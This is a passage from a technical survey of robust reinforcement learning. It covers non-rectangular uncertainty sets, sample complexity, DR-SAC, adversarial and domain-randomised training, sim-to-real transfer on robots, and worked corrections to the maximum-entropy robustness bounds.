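where d measures the distance between states. For each nominal next state s′, the calculation has to search for a bad state x nearby, which is harder than averaging an exponential when states are continuous. It also depends on the choice of d. If the states worth 10 and 0 are 1 unit apart, a radius of 0.1 moves 0.1 of the probability and gives 8. If they are 2 units apart, it moves only 0.05 and gives 8.5.

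### Why shared unknowns make the problem hard

Real uncertainty is often not rectangular, because one unknown quantity affects many states. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a number p between 0 and 1 affects two states, A and B. The best action in A earns 1 − p. In B, a cautious action earns 0 and a risky one earns 2p − 1. If every episode starts in B, the cautious action is best, since p might be 0. If half the episodes start in A, the cautious action gives a robust return of 0, since p might be 1. Taking the risky action half the time in B gives

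½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = ¼

whatever p is, because the risky action pays off exactly when A does badly. The right action in B therefore depends on how often episodes start in A, and a calculation that treats the states one at a time can't find it.

Even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for every case would also solve a large class of problems with no known efficient method. Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that uses a map of n cities joined by one-way roads. A system travels from city to city and earns 1 point whenever it is in its home city. There is only one action, so only one policy is possible. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads out of each city must add up to 1, and so must those of the roads into it.

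This condition links the cities, so the set is not rectangular. It also keeps the average time between visits home to at most n steps, so the return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary can reach that minimum only if some round trip visits every city exactly once. Computing the worst case would therefore determine whether such a trip exists. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

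The uncertainty set in this proof is convex, so convexity alone doesn't make the problem easy. The problem may still be manageable for some structured sets. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that a known hardness proof uses many simultaneous linear constraints, and instead studies sets with a single overall constraint. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that when a Bellman-type equation can solve a non-rectangular problem, an equivalent rectangular set exists.

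The usual solution is to enlarge the set until it is rectangular. The worst case over a larger set cannot be higher, so the bound remains valid, though it may be pessimistic. For the car whose mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, the enlarged set lets the mass differ from state to state. This does not loosen the bound if the car only has to brake, because the heaviest car is the worst case in every state. But if a light car handles crosswinds worse, the set now includes an impossible car that is heavy whenever it brakes and light whenever the wind blows.

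### When a robust return is a guarantee

The robust return is a lower bound on the true expected return if the true dynamics belong to U, but this argument gives no bound if they lie even slightly outside it. The Bellman update doesn't test whether they belong to U, because it uses only the nominal model and the radius.

The bound also measures safety only as well as the reward does. If the reward is −1 for a crash that ends the episode and 0 otherwise, an undiscounted robust return of −0.01 guarantees at most 0.01 expected collisions, the same limit as earlier, under every law in the set. Discounting weakens this guarantee considerably. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts less than 0.007 times as much as a crash at the start, so a policy could crash late in most episodes and still have a robust return close to zero.

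The second condition is that the computed number isn't higher than the true minimum. If the algorithm misses the worst dynamics, the number is too high. This can happen when the policy is run in only a few altered simulators, or against a trained adversary that doesn't find the worst case. The algorithm doesn't need to find the best policy, since the bound applies to whatever policy it evaluates.

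The dual formulas have the advantage of being maximisations, so a poor choice of α or β gives a number below the true worst case. In the KL example, β = 5 gives 7.3 instead of 8, still a valid lower bound. But the bound is guaranteed only if V and the nominal average are exact. With a finite table of states and a known nominal model, a computer can make the remaining error arbitrarily small. For deep networks trained on data, nobody has established that the uncertainty set contains the true dynamics or that the optimisation is exact.

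### How much data robustness needs

In practice, the nominal model usually comes from samples. Shi and colleagues assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any requested state and action. They then ask how many samples an algorithm needs to get within ε of the best robust return. Let there be S states and A actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary learning needs

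SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples, and robust learning with a total variation radius σ needs

SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε²)

when ε is small enough. The second number is never larger than the first. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it is ten times smaller. Shi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

The robust objective is harder but needs less data, because the adversary makes the states' values more alike. At every step it can send the system to the worst state with probability σ, which reduces the advantage of starting in a good state. With γ = 0.99, ordinary values can differ by up to 100 between states. With the same γ and σ = 0.1, robust values can differ by at most 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9, so errors in the estimated probabilities have less effect on them.

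The result is different for sets based on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each probability. With a radius of about 1, the requirement rises to SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²), a hundred times the ordinary number when γ = 0.99. This is probably because the set allows very large increases in the probability of rare events. With a radius of 1, the adversary can raise a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.01, so the learner has to estimate the frequency of events it hardly ever sees. At very large radii, the requirement keeps growing with the radius.

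Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) report in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the exact requirement remains open for many other sets. The comparisons also assume samples of every action in every state. When the learner has only a fixed dataset, Shi and colleagues replace SA in their upper bounds with 1/μ, where μ is the share of the data from the rarest state-action pair. If that share is one in a million, the factor is a million, however few states there are. In every case, the samples come from the nominal model, so collecting more of them does not show whether the radius is large enough for the real machine.

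### DR-SAC: a KL set for continuous control

Robots have continuous states and actions, so a table cannot store a value for each one. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapts the KL update to neural networks. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate the actions' values, and adds a bonus for policy entropy to the reward. The bonus is itself connected to worst-case return, but DR-SAC takes the worst case over an explicit KL set.

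DR-SAC learns offline, from a fixed dataset of past transitions. Each round of training works as follows.

1. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate samples resembling its training data, is fitted to the recorded transitions. It serves as the nominal model.
2. For each recorded state and action, it generates several possible next states, which the algorithm uses to estimate E[exp(−V/β)].
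3. Another network supplies a value of β for every state and action, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve a separate maximisation for each.
4. The value networks move towards the resulting worst-case target, and the policy network then moves towards actions with higher values.

The second step needs a generative model because the dataset usually holds only one next state for each recorded situation. With a single sample s′, the KL formula reduces to V(s′) − βδ. This is largest at β = 0, where it equals V(s′) and the robustness is lost. Using several samples reduces this problem, but for any fixed β the estimate is still too high on average. Errors in the autoencoder and the value networks can also raise the estimate. Errors in the network that supplies β matter less, since a poor β only lowers it.

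Cui and colleagues tested DR-SAC on five simulated tasks: Pendulum, Cartpole, LunarLander, Reacher and HalfCheetah. They trained each policy in the nominal simulator, then changed physical parameters or added noise. When they changed the pendulum's length by 20%, DR-SAC earned 35% more reward than SAC. On LunarLander, DR-SAC averaged a reward of 240 after a 20% change in engine power, while every other algorithm fell below 180. With engine power reduced by 30%, DR-SAC earned 9.8 times as much reward as SAC.

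That last figure is the largest gain in the experiments, and it somewhat overstates DR-SAC's advantage. If DR-SAC averaged no more at 30% than its 240 at 20%, SAC must have averaged about 24 or less, and dividing by such a small number produces a large ratio. On HalfCheetah, DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 as the damping of a joint varied by up to 50%, while SAC fell below 5,950, a gap of only about 6%.

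DR-SAC required moderately more computation than SAC, taking at most 2.6 times as long to train. RFQI, an earlier robust method based on total variation, took up to 23 times as long as DR-SAC. Using a network to supply β cut training time to less than 2% of that of a version that solved for each β separately, with comparable robustness.

These are good results for the tested changes, but they don't certify a worst case. The convergence proof assumes a finite number of actions, while all five tasks have continuous actions. The training also doesn't ensure that the altered simulators belong to the KL set. In a deterministic simulator such as Pendulum, lengthening the pendulum changes the next state, so the altered model's KL divergence from the exact nominal model is infinite. The autoencoder spreads its predictions over a range of states, which can make the divergence finite but doesn't guarantee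 that it is below δ.

### Adapting the radius during training

Choosing a large radius to cover uncertainty about the dynamics makes training harder, because the adversary can use the whole radius at every step. Even a total variation radius of 0.01 lets it force at least one jump to the worst state over 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An untrained policy then gets poor returns whatever it does, which leaves little signal for learning.

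Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small KL radius and adjust it as the policy improves. Their algorithm, DR-SPCRL, uses the fact that the best β in the KL formula measures how quickly the worst case deteriorates as the radius grows. In the worked example, β was 12.3, so raising the radius by 0.001 lowers the worst-case average by about 0.012. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the radius δ by

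δ ← δ − κ [ γβ̄/(1 − γ) + 2a(δ − δ_target) ]

where β̄ is the average β over a batch of data, κ is a step size and a sets how strongly the target attracts the radius. While robustness is cheap, the radius grows towards its target. When β̄ is large, growth slows or reverses.

The update can settle at a radius below the target because its two terms balance before δ reaches the target. The convergence theorem of Satheesh and colleagues contains corresponding error terms that longer training doesn't remove. The theorem shows only that the policy approaches a point where small changes to its parameters bring little improvement, and this need not be the best policy. The target radius is an input to the algorithm, so someone still has to decide which radius would cover the real machine.

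DR-SPCRL was tested with PPO, SAC and DDPG on four simulated robots, and its reported gain in return under perturbation averaged 24.1%. The table gives average returns for the PPO versions when the simulator rescales each physical parameter at random by up to 10%.

| Robot | Plain PPO | Fixed large radius | Adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,468 | 1,517 | 2,339 |
| Walker2d | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 |
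| Humanoid | 133 | 132 | 216 |
| Hopper | 1,083 | 529 | 1,280 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, robust training with a fixed large radius did much worse than training without robustness, even though the test included the kind of change that robust training is meant to handle. The adaptive radius gave the best average on all four robots, but its lead was not always clear. When Walker2d's parameters varied by up to 50%, it earned 636 and plain PPO earned 611. The averages come from five seeds, and on Humanoid the adaptive version's average of 216 has a 95% confidence interval that extends almost 100 points on either side.

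## Training against adversaries and in randomised simulators

The robust Bellman update requires a nominal model and a formula for the worst transition law near it. For a complicated robot, it is often easier to disturb the simulator during training so that the policy learns to handle disturbances. Some methods train a second neural network to find harmful disturbances, while others draw the simulator's physical parameters at random.

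### A second player that pushes

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) is based on the observation that an error in a model can act like an extra force. Suppose the car approaching the wall weighs 1,000 kg and its brakes exert 6,000 N, so it slows at 6 m/s². A wet road that cuts this to 4 m/s² has the same effect as a forward push of 2,000 N. A policy that withstands every push up to 2,000 N should therefore also cope with the wet road, even if the simulator contains only dry roads.

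Their method, RARL, trains two networks. The protagonist is the policy itself. The adversary observes the same state and applies forces at points the designer has chosen, such as the foot of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When the protagonist earns a reward r, the adversary earns −r. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run both networks in the simulator, and update the protagonist to raise its return.
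2. Hold the protagonist fixed, run both again, and update the adversary to lower that return.

Training a policy against an adversary approximately solves the max-min problem of a robust Markov decision process. A limit on the adversary's force replaces the radius around the nominal model.

The adversary learned to push in ways that make physical sense. In a task where a cart balances a pole, it pushed a tilted pole further over when the cart stood still. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up.

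Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and compared them with policies trained by TRPO alone. Without disturbances, RARL's best policy earned a reward of 5,444 on HalfCheetah against 5,093 for TRPO, and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d. On Hopper and Swimmer it earned about 1% less. When the researchers changed the robots' mass and friction after training, the RARL policies kept more of their reward than the TRPO policies in most combinations. All the tests took place in simulation.

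### Disturbing the action

An adversary that applies forces needs access to the inside of a simulator. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let it interfere only with the policy's action. In their probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability α at each step. In their noisy version, the system executes the mixture

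(1 − α)a + αā

where a is the policy's action and ā the adversary's.

With α = 0.1 in the noisy version, a car that brakes fully while the adversary releases the brake slows at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 m/s² and stops in 13.3 m. In the probabilistic version, the brake fails completely on about one step in ten, which is more like a sudden fault than a slippery road. The noisy version would need α = 1/3 to reproduce the wet road.

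The theory is stronger for the probabilistic version. Tessler and colleagues show that it is a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set. Each transition distribution in the set lies within a total variation distance of α from the original, but the adversary can reach only next states that some action could produce. A deterministic policy is optimal, and their algorithm converges to it if every calculation is exact. In the noisy version, the optimal policy may have to randomise. Tessler and colleagues regard both versions as heuristics when used with neural networks.

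They tuned the method on Hopper with values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, using five seeds and testing each policy for 100 episodes on masses not seen in training. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version showed no clear pattern. On most of the other tasks, both versions beat the plain algorithm, even without disturbances. The probabilistic version did worse than the plain algorithm at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the task to be solvable.

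### Populations of adversaries

A policy trained against a single adversary can also overfit to that adversary's behaviour. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, imagine a robot walking east in a wind that an adversary controls. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or changes direction.

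The RAP method draws one adversary at random from a population for each rollout, and updates each adversary only on its own rollouts. A policy that adapts too closely to one adversary is then vulnerable to another. In tests against adversaries from other training runs, policies trained against a single adversary did very badly, although they did well against their own, while policies trained against three held up against all of them.

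The table gives each robot's average returns over ten seeds on its eight test tasks, in which some body parts had high friction and others low. The last row is for a policy trained without an adversary, in a simulator that drew mass and friction at random for each rollout.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
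| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries helped a lot on Hopper, somewhat on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. On a simpler set of Hopper tasks, a policy trained against a single adversary scored slightly lower than plain PPO, at 1,094 against 1,182. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto and colleagues got better results from one adversary because they chose by hand where it could push. Using more than three adversaries did not help further on Hopper, perhaps because each then gets a smaller share of the training. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical explanation for why populations work.

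### Randomising the simulator

Training in a randomly varying simulator is called domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it for vision. They trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised the physics instead:

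1. List the simulator's uncertain parameters and choose a distribution for each.
2. Draw a set of values at the start of an episode and hold it fixed until the end.
3. Run the policy and update it to raise its return.
4. Repeat with new values, then run the finished policy on the real robot without further training.

Their list had 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of a robot arm, the friction of a puck and the height of the table. Sensor noise and the time between actions varied at every step. The policy was a network with memory, so it could infer the friction from how the puck had responded so far. On a real arm, it pushed the puck to its target about as well as in simulation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) made the random environments progressively harder. Their policy was trained only in simulation and solved the cube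 with a real robot hand.

The objective of this training is

maximise over π the average of J(π, μ) over μ

where μ stands for the simulator's parameters. A robust objective would take the minimum over μ. The braking example shows what difference this makes. Let the policy choose only how far from the wall to begin full braking at 12 m/s. As before, the car needs 12 m at 6 m/s² and 18 m at 4 m/s². A stop earns 100 points, less 10 for each metre beyond 12 at which braking begins, and a crash earns nothing.

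Training only at a deceleration of 4 m/s² gives a policy that starts braking at 18 m, stops on every road in the range and earns 40 points. Training on decelerations drawn uniformly between 4 and 6 m/s² gives one that starts braking at 16.2 m. This raises the average to 45 points, but the car crashes on about 22% of roads. If the penalty for a crash is 50 points or more, the average is also highest at 18 m, so both kinds of training give the same policy. The safety of a policy trained on an average therefore depends on the penalty for failure, much as it did with a fixed penalty on cost.

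Random training has an advantage, though, if the policy has memory. A car that touches its brakes early can estimate the grip and then begin braking at the right point for that road. With perfect knowledge of the grip, it would average 74 points and never crash. Training only at 4 m/s² doesn't teach the policy to estimate the grip, because the grip never varies. It also requires the designer to know the worst case in advance. The worst case is obvious for brakes, but it usually isn't with 95 parameters, and the worst combination can change as the policy changes.

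*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) falls between adversarial training and plain randomisation. It draws many simulators and updates the policy only on the worst 10% of rollouts, which amounts to maximising a CVaR of the return. Hopper policies trained with a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over at even slightly different masses. A policy trained by EPOpt on masses centred on 6 did well across the whole tested range.

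Average return across randomised simulators can also be hard to optimise. In tests by Vinitsky and colleagues on HalfCheetah, a policy trained on randomised masses and frictions averaged a return of 3,864 over that same range, while one trained with plain PPO averaged 5,659. A policy with a better average evidently existed, but randomised training had settled on one that did well at low friction and badly elsewhere. With a higher friction range, randomised training produced the most robust policy.

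### Transfer to real robots

The best recent measurements on hardware come mostly from policies that imitate demonstrations, so they test randomisation more directly than reinforcement learning. *DISCOVERSE* (2025) reports that a policy trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 55% of real trials on average across several tasks, such as closing a laptop. Randomly changing the colours, brightness and background of the training images raised this to 86.5%, while training on real demonstrations gave 98.5%. With data from MuJoCo, a simulator with plainer images, the same randomisation raised success only from 14.5% to 26.5%, still below the 55% achieved with realistic images and no randomisation.

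The choice of what to vary also matters. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), policies trained on unvaried simulated data transferred badly. Varying the camera position and table height helped most, and varying these together with background, lighting and clutter gave the best results. *AffordSim* (2026) tested how widely to vary an object's position in a task where a robot puts a banana on a plate. The banana's real position varied within a 10 cm window. Pi 0.5, a large pretrained model, succeeded in 10% of trials when the position did not vary in training, 30% with a 10 cm range, 50% with 20 cm and 40% with 30 cm. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the drop from 50% to 40% reflects one more failure. The wider ranges also came with more demonstrations, so the gain from range alone is hard to isolate.

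Varying training conditions evenly can waste effort if failures are concentrated in a few situations. *Fail2Progress* (2025) reports an average success rate of 48% with random training data and 86% with simulated data targeting the robot's past failures. The gap widened as the number of objects grew. Real data can also correct the simulator. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes methods that run a policy briefly on the real machine, find the simulator settings that best match that machine, and retrain the policy.

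Data from a real robot can reveal problems that do not appear in simulation. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes a check on a policy for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. The researchers recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the real robot and measured how much several value networks disagreed on those data. The new policy walked stably in simulation, but the disagreement exceeded a threshold, so they did not deploy it. After adaptation, the disagreement fell below an updated threshold, and they ran the policy in 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and terrazzo. They call the adapted policy certified as safe, but agreement among similarly trained networks does not bound the probability of a fall.

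### Why alternating training can fail

Random simulators at least give the policy a fixed target. With an adversary, each player's best response changes whenever the other learns. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can destabilise even a system with a single number x as its state:

x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

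The controller chooses u = −Kx and the adversary chooses w = −Lx, so each step multiplies x by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The controller minimises and the adversary maximises the cost per step, x² + u² − 2.07w², where the last term penalises the adversary for large w. At the equilibrium, K is about −5.5 and L about 0.88, which gives a factor of 0.36, well within the stable range.

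If training begins with K = −4.6 and L = 0, the factor is 0.63, so the controller is stable when the adversary does not push. Training the adversary with K fixed then keeps raising L, because a larger L keeps x away from zero for longer, which hurts the controller more than the pushes penalise the adversary. Once L passes 2.47, the factor exceeds 1 and x grows without limit.

A better starting controller doesn't always help. With K = −6.6, the adversary has a best response, L = −2.56, that leaves the system stable. But if the controller then trains against this fixed adversary, its cost per step is (K² − 12.6)x², which is negative when K is −3, for example. The controller can then lower its cost by letting x grow, because the adversary is penalised for its pushes, which grow with x. Zhang and colleagues found that training from this starting point eventually leads to instability, even with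 tiny steps.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to recompute the adversary's best response before every small update of the controller. The starting controller must also keep the cost finite under the worst disturbance, which is a stronger condition than stability without disturbances. They prove that training then converges to the equilibrium and that every controller produced during training meets this condition. The proof covers linear dynamics with quadratic costs and doesn't extend to neural networks controlling a humanoid.

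### Weak and overpowering adversaries

Even if training converges, the adversary may be weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots, notes that an adversary rewarded only with the negative of the policy's reward may stop improving, and the policy then overfits to a weak opponent. It proposes adding a separate reward for the adversary when it causes safety failures.

An adversary that is too strong causes the opposite problem. If it can push the car forward with 6,000 N, it cancels the brakes completely, so every approach to the wall may end in a crash and the best policy is to stay parked. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that for systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful attack is easier than learning a stable policy. Such an adversary can make the final policy less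 robust. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (2022) has the adversary optimise a mixture of two extreme objectives, which keeps the task solvable and lets the designer control how cautious the policy becomes.

You can't tell from the training return alone which problem has occurred. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a high return may be due to a weak adversary and a low one to a weak policy.

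### From good results to a guarantee

A trained adversary may miss the worst case, so a policy's average return against it is not the lower bound needed for a guarantee. A useful test is to freeze the policy and train several new adversaries against it, since each may find a weakness that the others missed. This can bring the estimate down towards the true minimum, but it cannot establish a lower bound.

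Even the true minimum would cover only the disturbances the adversary could produce. A quarter-second delay in the brake line removes all braking for that time, while a noisy adversary with α = 0.1 can never remove more than a tenth of the braking. Vinitsky and colleagues note that an adversary acting through the robot's motors may be unable to imitate many changes in mass and friction.

Good results in randomised simulators are evidence about average performance over the distribution the designer chose. Applying that evidence to the real machine requires a bound on how much performance can drop from the simulator to the machine. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that all the bounds its authors know of for domain randomisation assume, at minimum, a finite set of actions. Most robot controllers, including the one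 in that study, choose actions from a continuous range.

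## Maximum-entropy learning as a lower bound on worst-case return

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning relies only on the bonus for random behaviour that SAC and several other widely used algorithms already add to the reward. It does not need the second network used in adversarial training or the list of parameters to vary that a randomised simulator requires. Researchers had noticed that the resulting policies often cope well with disturbances, and Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, offered a proof that maximum-entropy learning maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of reward functions and dynamics. Both halves of the proof leave out a constant. Restoring it hardly affects the result for rewards but greatly weakens the result for dynamics.

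### The entropy bonus

The maximum-entropy objective is

J_ME(π) = E[ Σ ( r(s, a) + α H(π(· | s)) ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode and H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s) is the policy entropy in state s. Entropy is 0 when the policy always takes the same action, and reaches its maximum, ln A, when it picks uniformly among A actions. The coefficient α, also called the temperature, sets how many points of reward one unit of entropy is worth. At α = 0 the objective is the ordinary expected return.

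In a task with a single decision (a bandit), the best policy under this objective is the softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α). If two actions earn rewards of 2 and 1, the softmax takes the better one with probability 0.73 at α = 1, 0.52 at α = 10, and practically always at α = 0.1. In longer tasks the same formula applies, with the action's long-run value in place of its reward. That value includes future entropy bonuses, so the policy also moves towards states where acting randomly loses little reward.

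### When the reward function changes

Suppose the true reward function is r̃ rather than r, and let Δ(a) = r(a) − r̃(a) be the amount by which it pays less for action a. With α = 1, the adversary may choose any r̃ that satisfies

ln Σ exp(Δ(a)) ≤ ε

Because of the exponential, the sum grows quickly with the size of a cut. Cutting one action's reward by 3 raises its term from 1 to about 20, while raising another action's reward can lower the sum by at most 1.

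For any policy π, the left-hand side can be rewritten as an average over the policy's own actions:

ln Σ exp(Δ(a)) = ln Σ π(a) exp(Δ(a) − ln π(a)) ≥ Σ π(a) (Δ(a) − ln π(a)) = E[Δ] + H(π)

The middle step is Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. It follows that E[Δ] is at most ε − H(π), and therefore

E[r̃] ≥ E[r] + H(π) − ε

In the bandit with rewards 2 and 1, and with ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, this gives the following guarantees.

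| Policy | Probability of the better action | Average reward in training | Entropy | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Softmax | 0.73 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 1.50 |

The adversary can cut the reward of the deterministic policy's chosen action by almost ln 2 if it makes the other action extremely rewarding, which doesn't help a policy that never takes that action. The worst reward function for the softmax policy gives a reward of 1.62 for both actions, so no other choice of probabilities would do better. The adversary cannot lower the uniform policy's expected reward by changing the rewards.

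The same inequality holds for a whole episode if the limit applies to the sum over all steps, averaged over the states that the policy visits. The adversary can then make large cuts in a few states or small ones in many. The set also depends on the policy, because the adversary knows which states the policy visits. Imposing the limit ε/T in every state, where T is the number of steps, gives a smaller set that is the same for all policies and has the same guarantee.

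Eysenbach and Levine's theorem omits the −ε. It states that, for some positive ε, the worst-case return equals the maximum-entropy objective. The proof replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty, a standard step, but drops the resulting −ε, so the stated equality holds only at ε = 0. For the softmax policy, it gives a worst-case return of 2.31, which is higher than the training reward for either action. At ε = 0, the two exponentials must sum to 1 or less, which requires both values of Δ to be negative. The set therefore contains only reward functions that give both actions more than r. The original reward function belongs to the set only if ε is at least ln 2. For a fixed ε, the omission doesn't change which policy is best, but it overstates that policy's guaranteed return by ε.

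### The coefficient and the size of the set

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier formulations neglect either α or the adversary's budget, and they give a version with both. If there are A actions and the reward function satisfies

α ln[ (1/A) Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ] ≤ b

then

E[r̃] ≥ E[r] + α (H(π) − ln A) − b

A budget of b = 0 is now just enough to include the original reward function, which makes b easier to interpret than ε. A policy's entropy is at most ln A, so the entropy term is never positive. It acts as a penalty for having less than the maximum entropy rather than a bonus for randomness.

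For a fixed budget, a larger α makes the set larger. As α approaches 0, the adversary may not cut any action's reward by more than b. When α is very large, only the average cut over all actions matters, so the adversary can offset a deep cut to one action's reward by raising another's. The best achievable guarantee therefore falls as α grows. In the bandit with b = 0, it is 1.93 at α = 0.1, 1.62 at α = 1 and 1.52 at α = 5.

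Eysenbach and Levine report in an appendix that a higher temperature instead shrinks the set, a result they call somewhat surprising. They hold ε at 0, which means b = −α ln A in the other notation, so their budget falls as α rises.

A designer who already has a list of possible reward functions can also derive a training reward from it. Eysenbach and Levine look for a reward r* such that Σ exp(r*(a) − r′(a)) ≤ 1 for every r′ on the list. This is the case ε = 0, so the maximum-entropy objective for r* is a lower bound on the worst-case reward over the list. On ten bandits, each with five actions and five candidate reward functions, the resulting policies averaged 91% of the best possible worst-case reward. Choosing actions uniformly at random reached 60%, and optimising each action's lowest reward reached 56%.

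### Penalties relative to a reference policy

The difference ln A − H(π) is the KL divergence from π to the uniform policy, so an entropy bonus amounts to a penalty for departing from uniform behaviour. Many methods penalise departures from some other reference policy π₀ instead. The derivation carries over if π₀(a) replaces 1/A. If

α ln Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ b

then

E[r̃] ≥ E[r] − α KL(π‖π₀) − b

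Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues studied this link between regularisers and adversarial rewards in *Your Policy Regularizer Is Secretly an Adversary* (2022).

The adversary can cut rewards more for actions that the reference policy π₀ rarely takes. With α = 1 and b = 0.1, an adversary that changes only one action's reward can cut it by at most 0.19 if π₀ takes that action half the time, but by up to 4.7 if π₀ takes it once in a thousand times. Allowing larger errors for rare actions is sensible if the reward model was built from the reference policy's behaviour, because the model then has little data on those actions.

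### From rewards to dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine's main theorem concerns changes in the dynamics. Let p be the nominal dynamics and p̃ the adversary's. In each state s that the policy visits, they measure the change by

ln Σ p(s′ | s, a′) / p̃(s′ | s, a′)

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and next states s′. The total over an episode, averaged over episodes in the nominal model, may be at most ε.

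The theorem doesn't apply to the reward r that the designer cares about. To do well on r under changed dynamics, the policy has to train on a pessimistic reward,

r̄ = (1/T) ln r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a)

where the second term is the entropy of the next state. All rewards must be positive for the logarithm to exist. The logarithm makes the policy avoid very low rewards. A policy that earns 1 at every step scores higher than one that alternates between 2 and 0.1, although the second has the higher average. The transition term favours states where the outcome is already random. It is constant, and so doesn't matter, if the noise is the same everywhere, but otherwise computing it requires a good model of the dynamics.

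The proof has four steps, here with the constant kept in.

1. Write the expected return under p̃ as an average over episodes in the nominal model, weighting each episode by the product of the ratios p̃/p along it. This is importance weighting.
2. Take the logarithm and apply Jensen's inequality. The log of the expected return is at least E[ln Σr] − E[Σ ln(p/p̃)], with both averages taken in the nominal model.
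3. Apply Jensen's inequality again to the rewards, which gives ln Σr ≥ ln T + (1/T) Σ ln r.
4. Treat ln(p/p̃) as if it were a cut in reward, and use the earlier inequality with pairs of actions and next states in place of actions. The expected total of these cuts is at most ε minus the total entropy of the pairs, which is the policy entropy plus the transition entropy.

The result is

expected return under p̃ ≥ T exp( J_ME(π; p, r̄) − ε )

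where J_ME(π; p, r̄) is the maximum-entropy objective with the nominal dynamics and the pessimistic reward. The adversary's probabilities must also add up to 1, but ignoring this only gives the adversary more freedom, so the lower bound stays valid.

The published inequality again lacks the −ε, and here a small example refutes it. In a task with one state, one step, a reward of 1 and two equally likely actions, the log of the reward is 0, the next state is certain, and the policy entropy is ln 2, so the published bound is exp(ln 2) = 2. But the policy earns only 1, or 1.69 with the entropy bonus that the theorem includes on the left-hand side. Only one law of motion is possible, and it belongs to the set if ε is at least ln 2. Restoring the −ε term with ε = ln 2 lowers the bound to 1, which is correct.

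### How much of the dynamics bound is left

Including the nominal dynamics in the set uses up a large part of ε. When p̃ equals p, every ratio is 1, so the sum is the number of possible pairs of action and next state, and the logarithm of that number is at least the entropy of the pairs. As with rewards, the entropy terms can therefore never raise the guarantee above the policy's return in the nominal model.

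The loss builds up quickly over an episode. Suppose the nominal dynamics are deterministic, there are two actions, and each of 100 steps earns 1 point. Suppose also that ε = 100 ln(2/0.99), or about 70.3, which is just large enough for the adversary to divert the system with probability 1% at every step, whichever action the policy takes. The guaranteed return is then 37 out of 100 for a uniformly random policy, but 0.0006 for a policy that takes one action 73% of the time.

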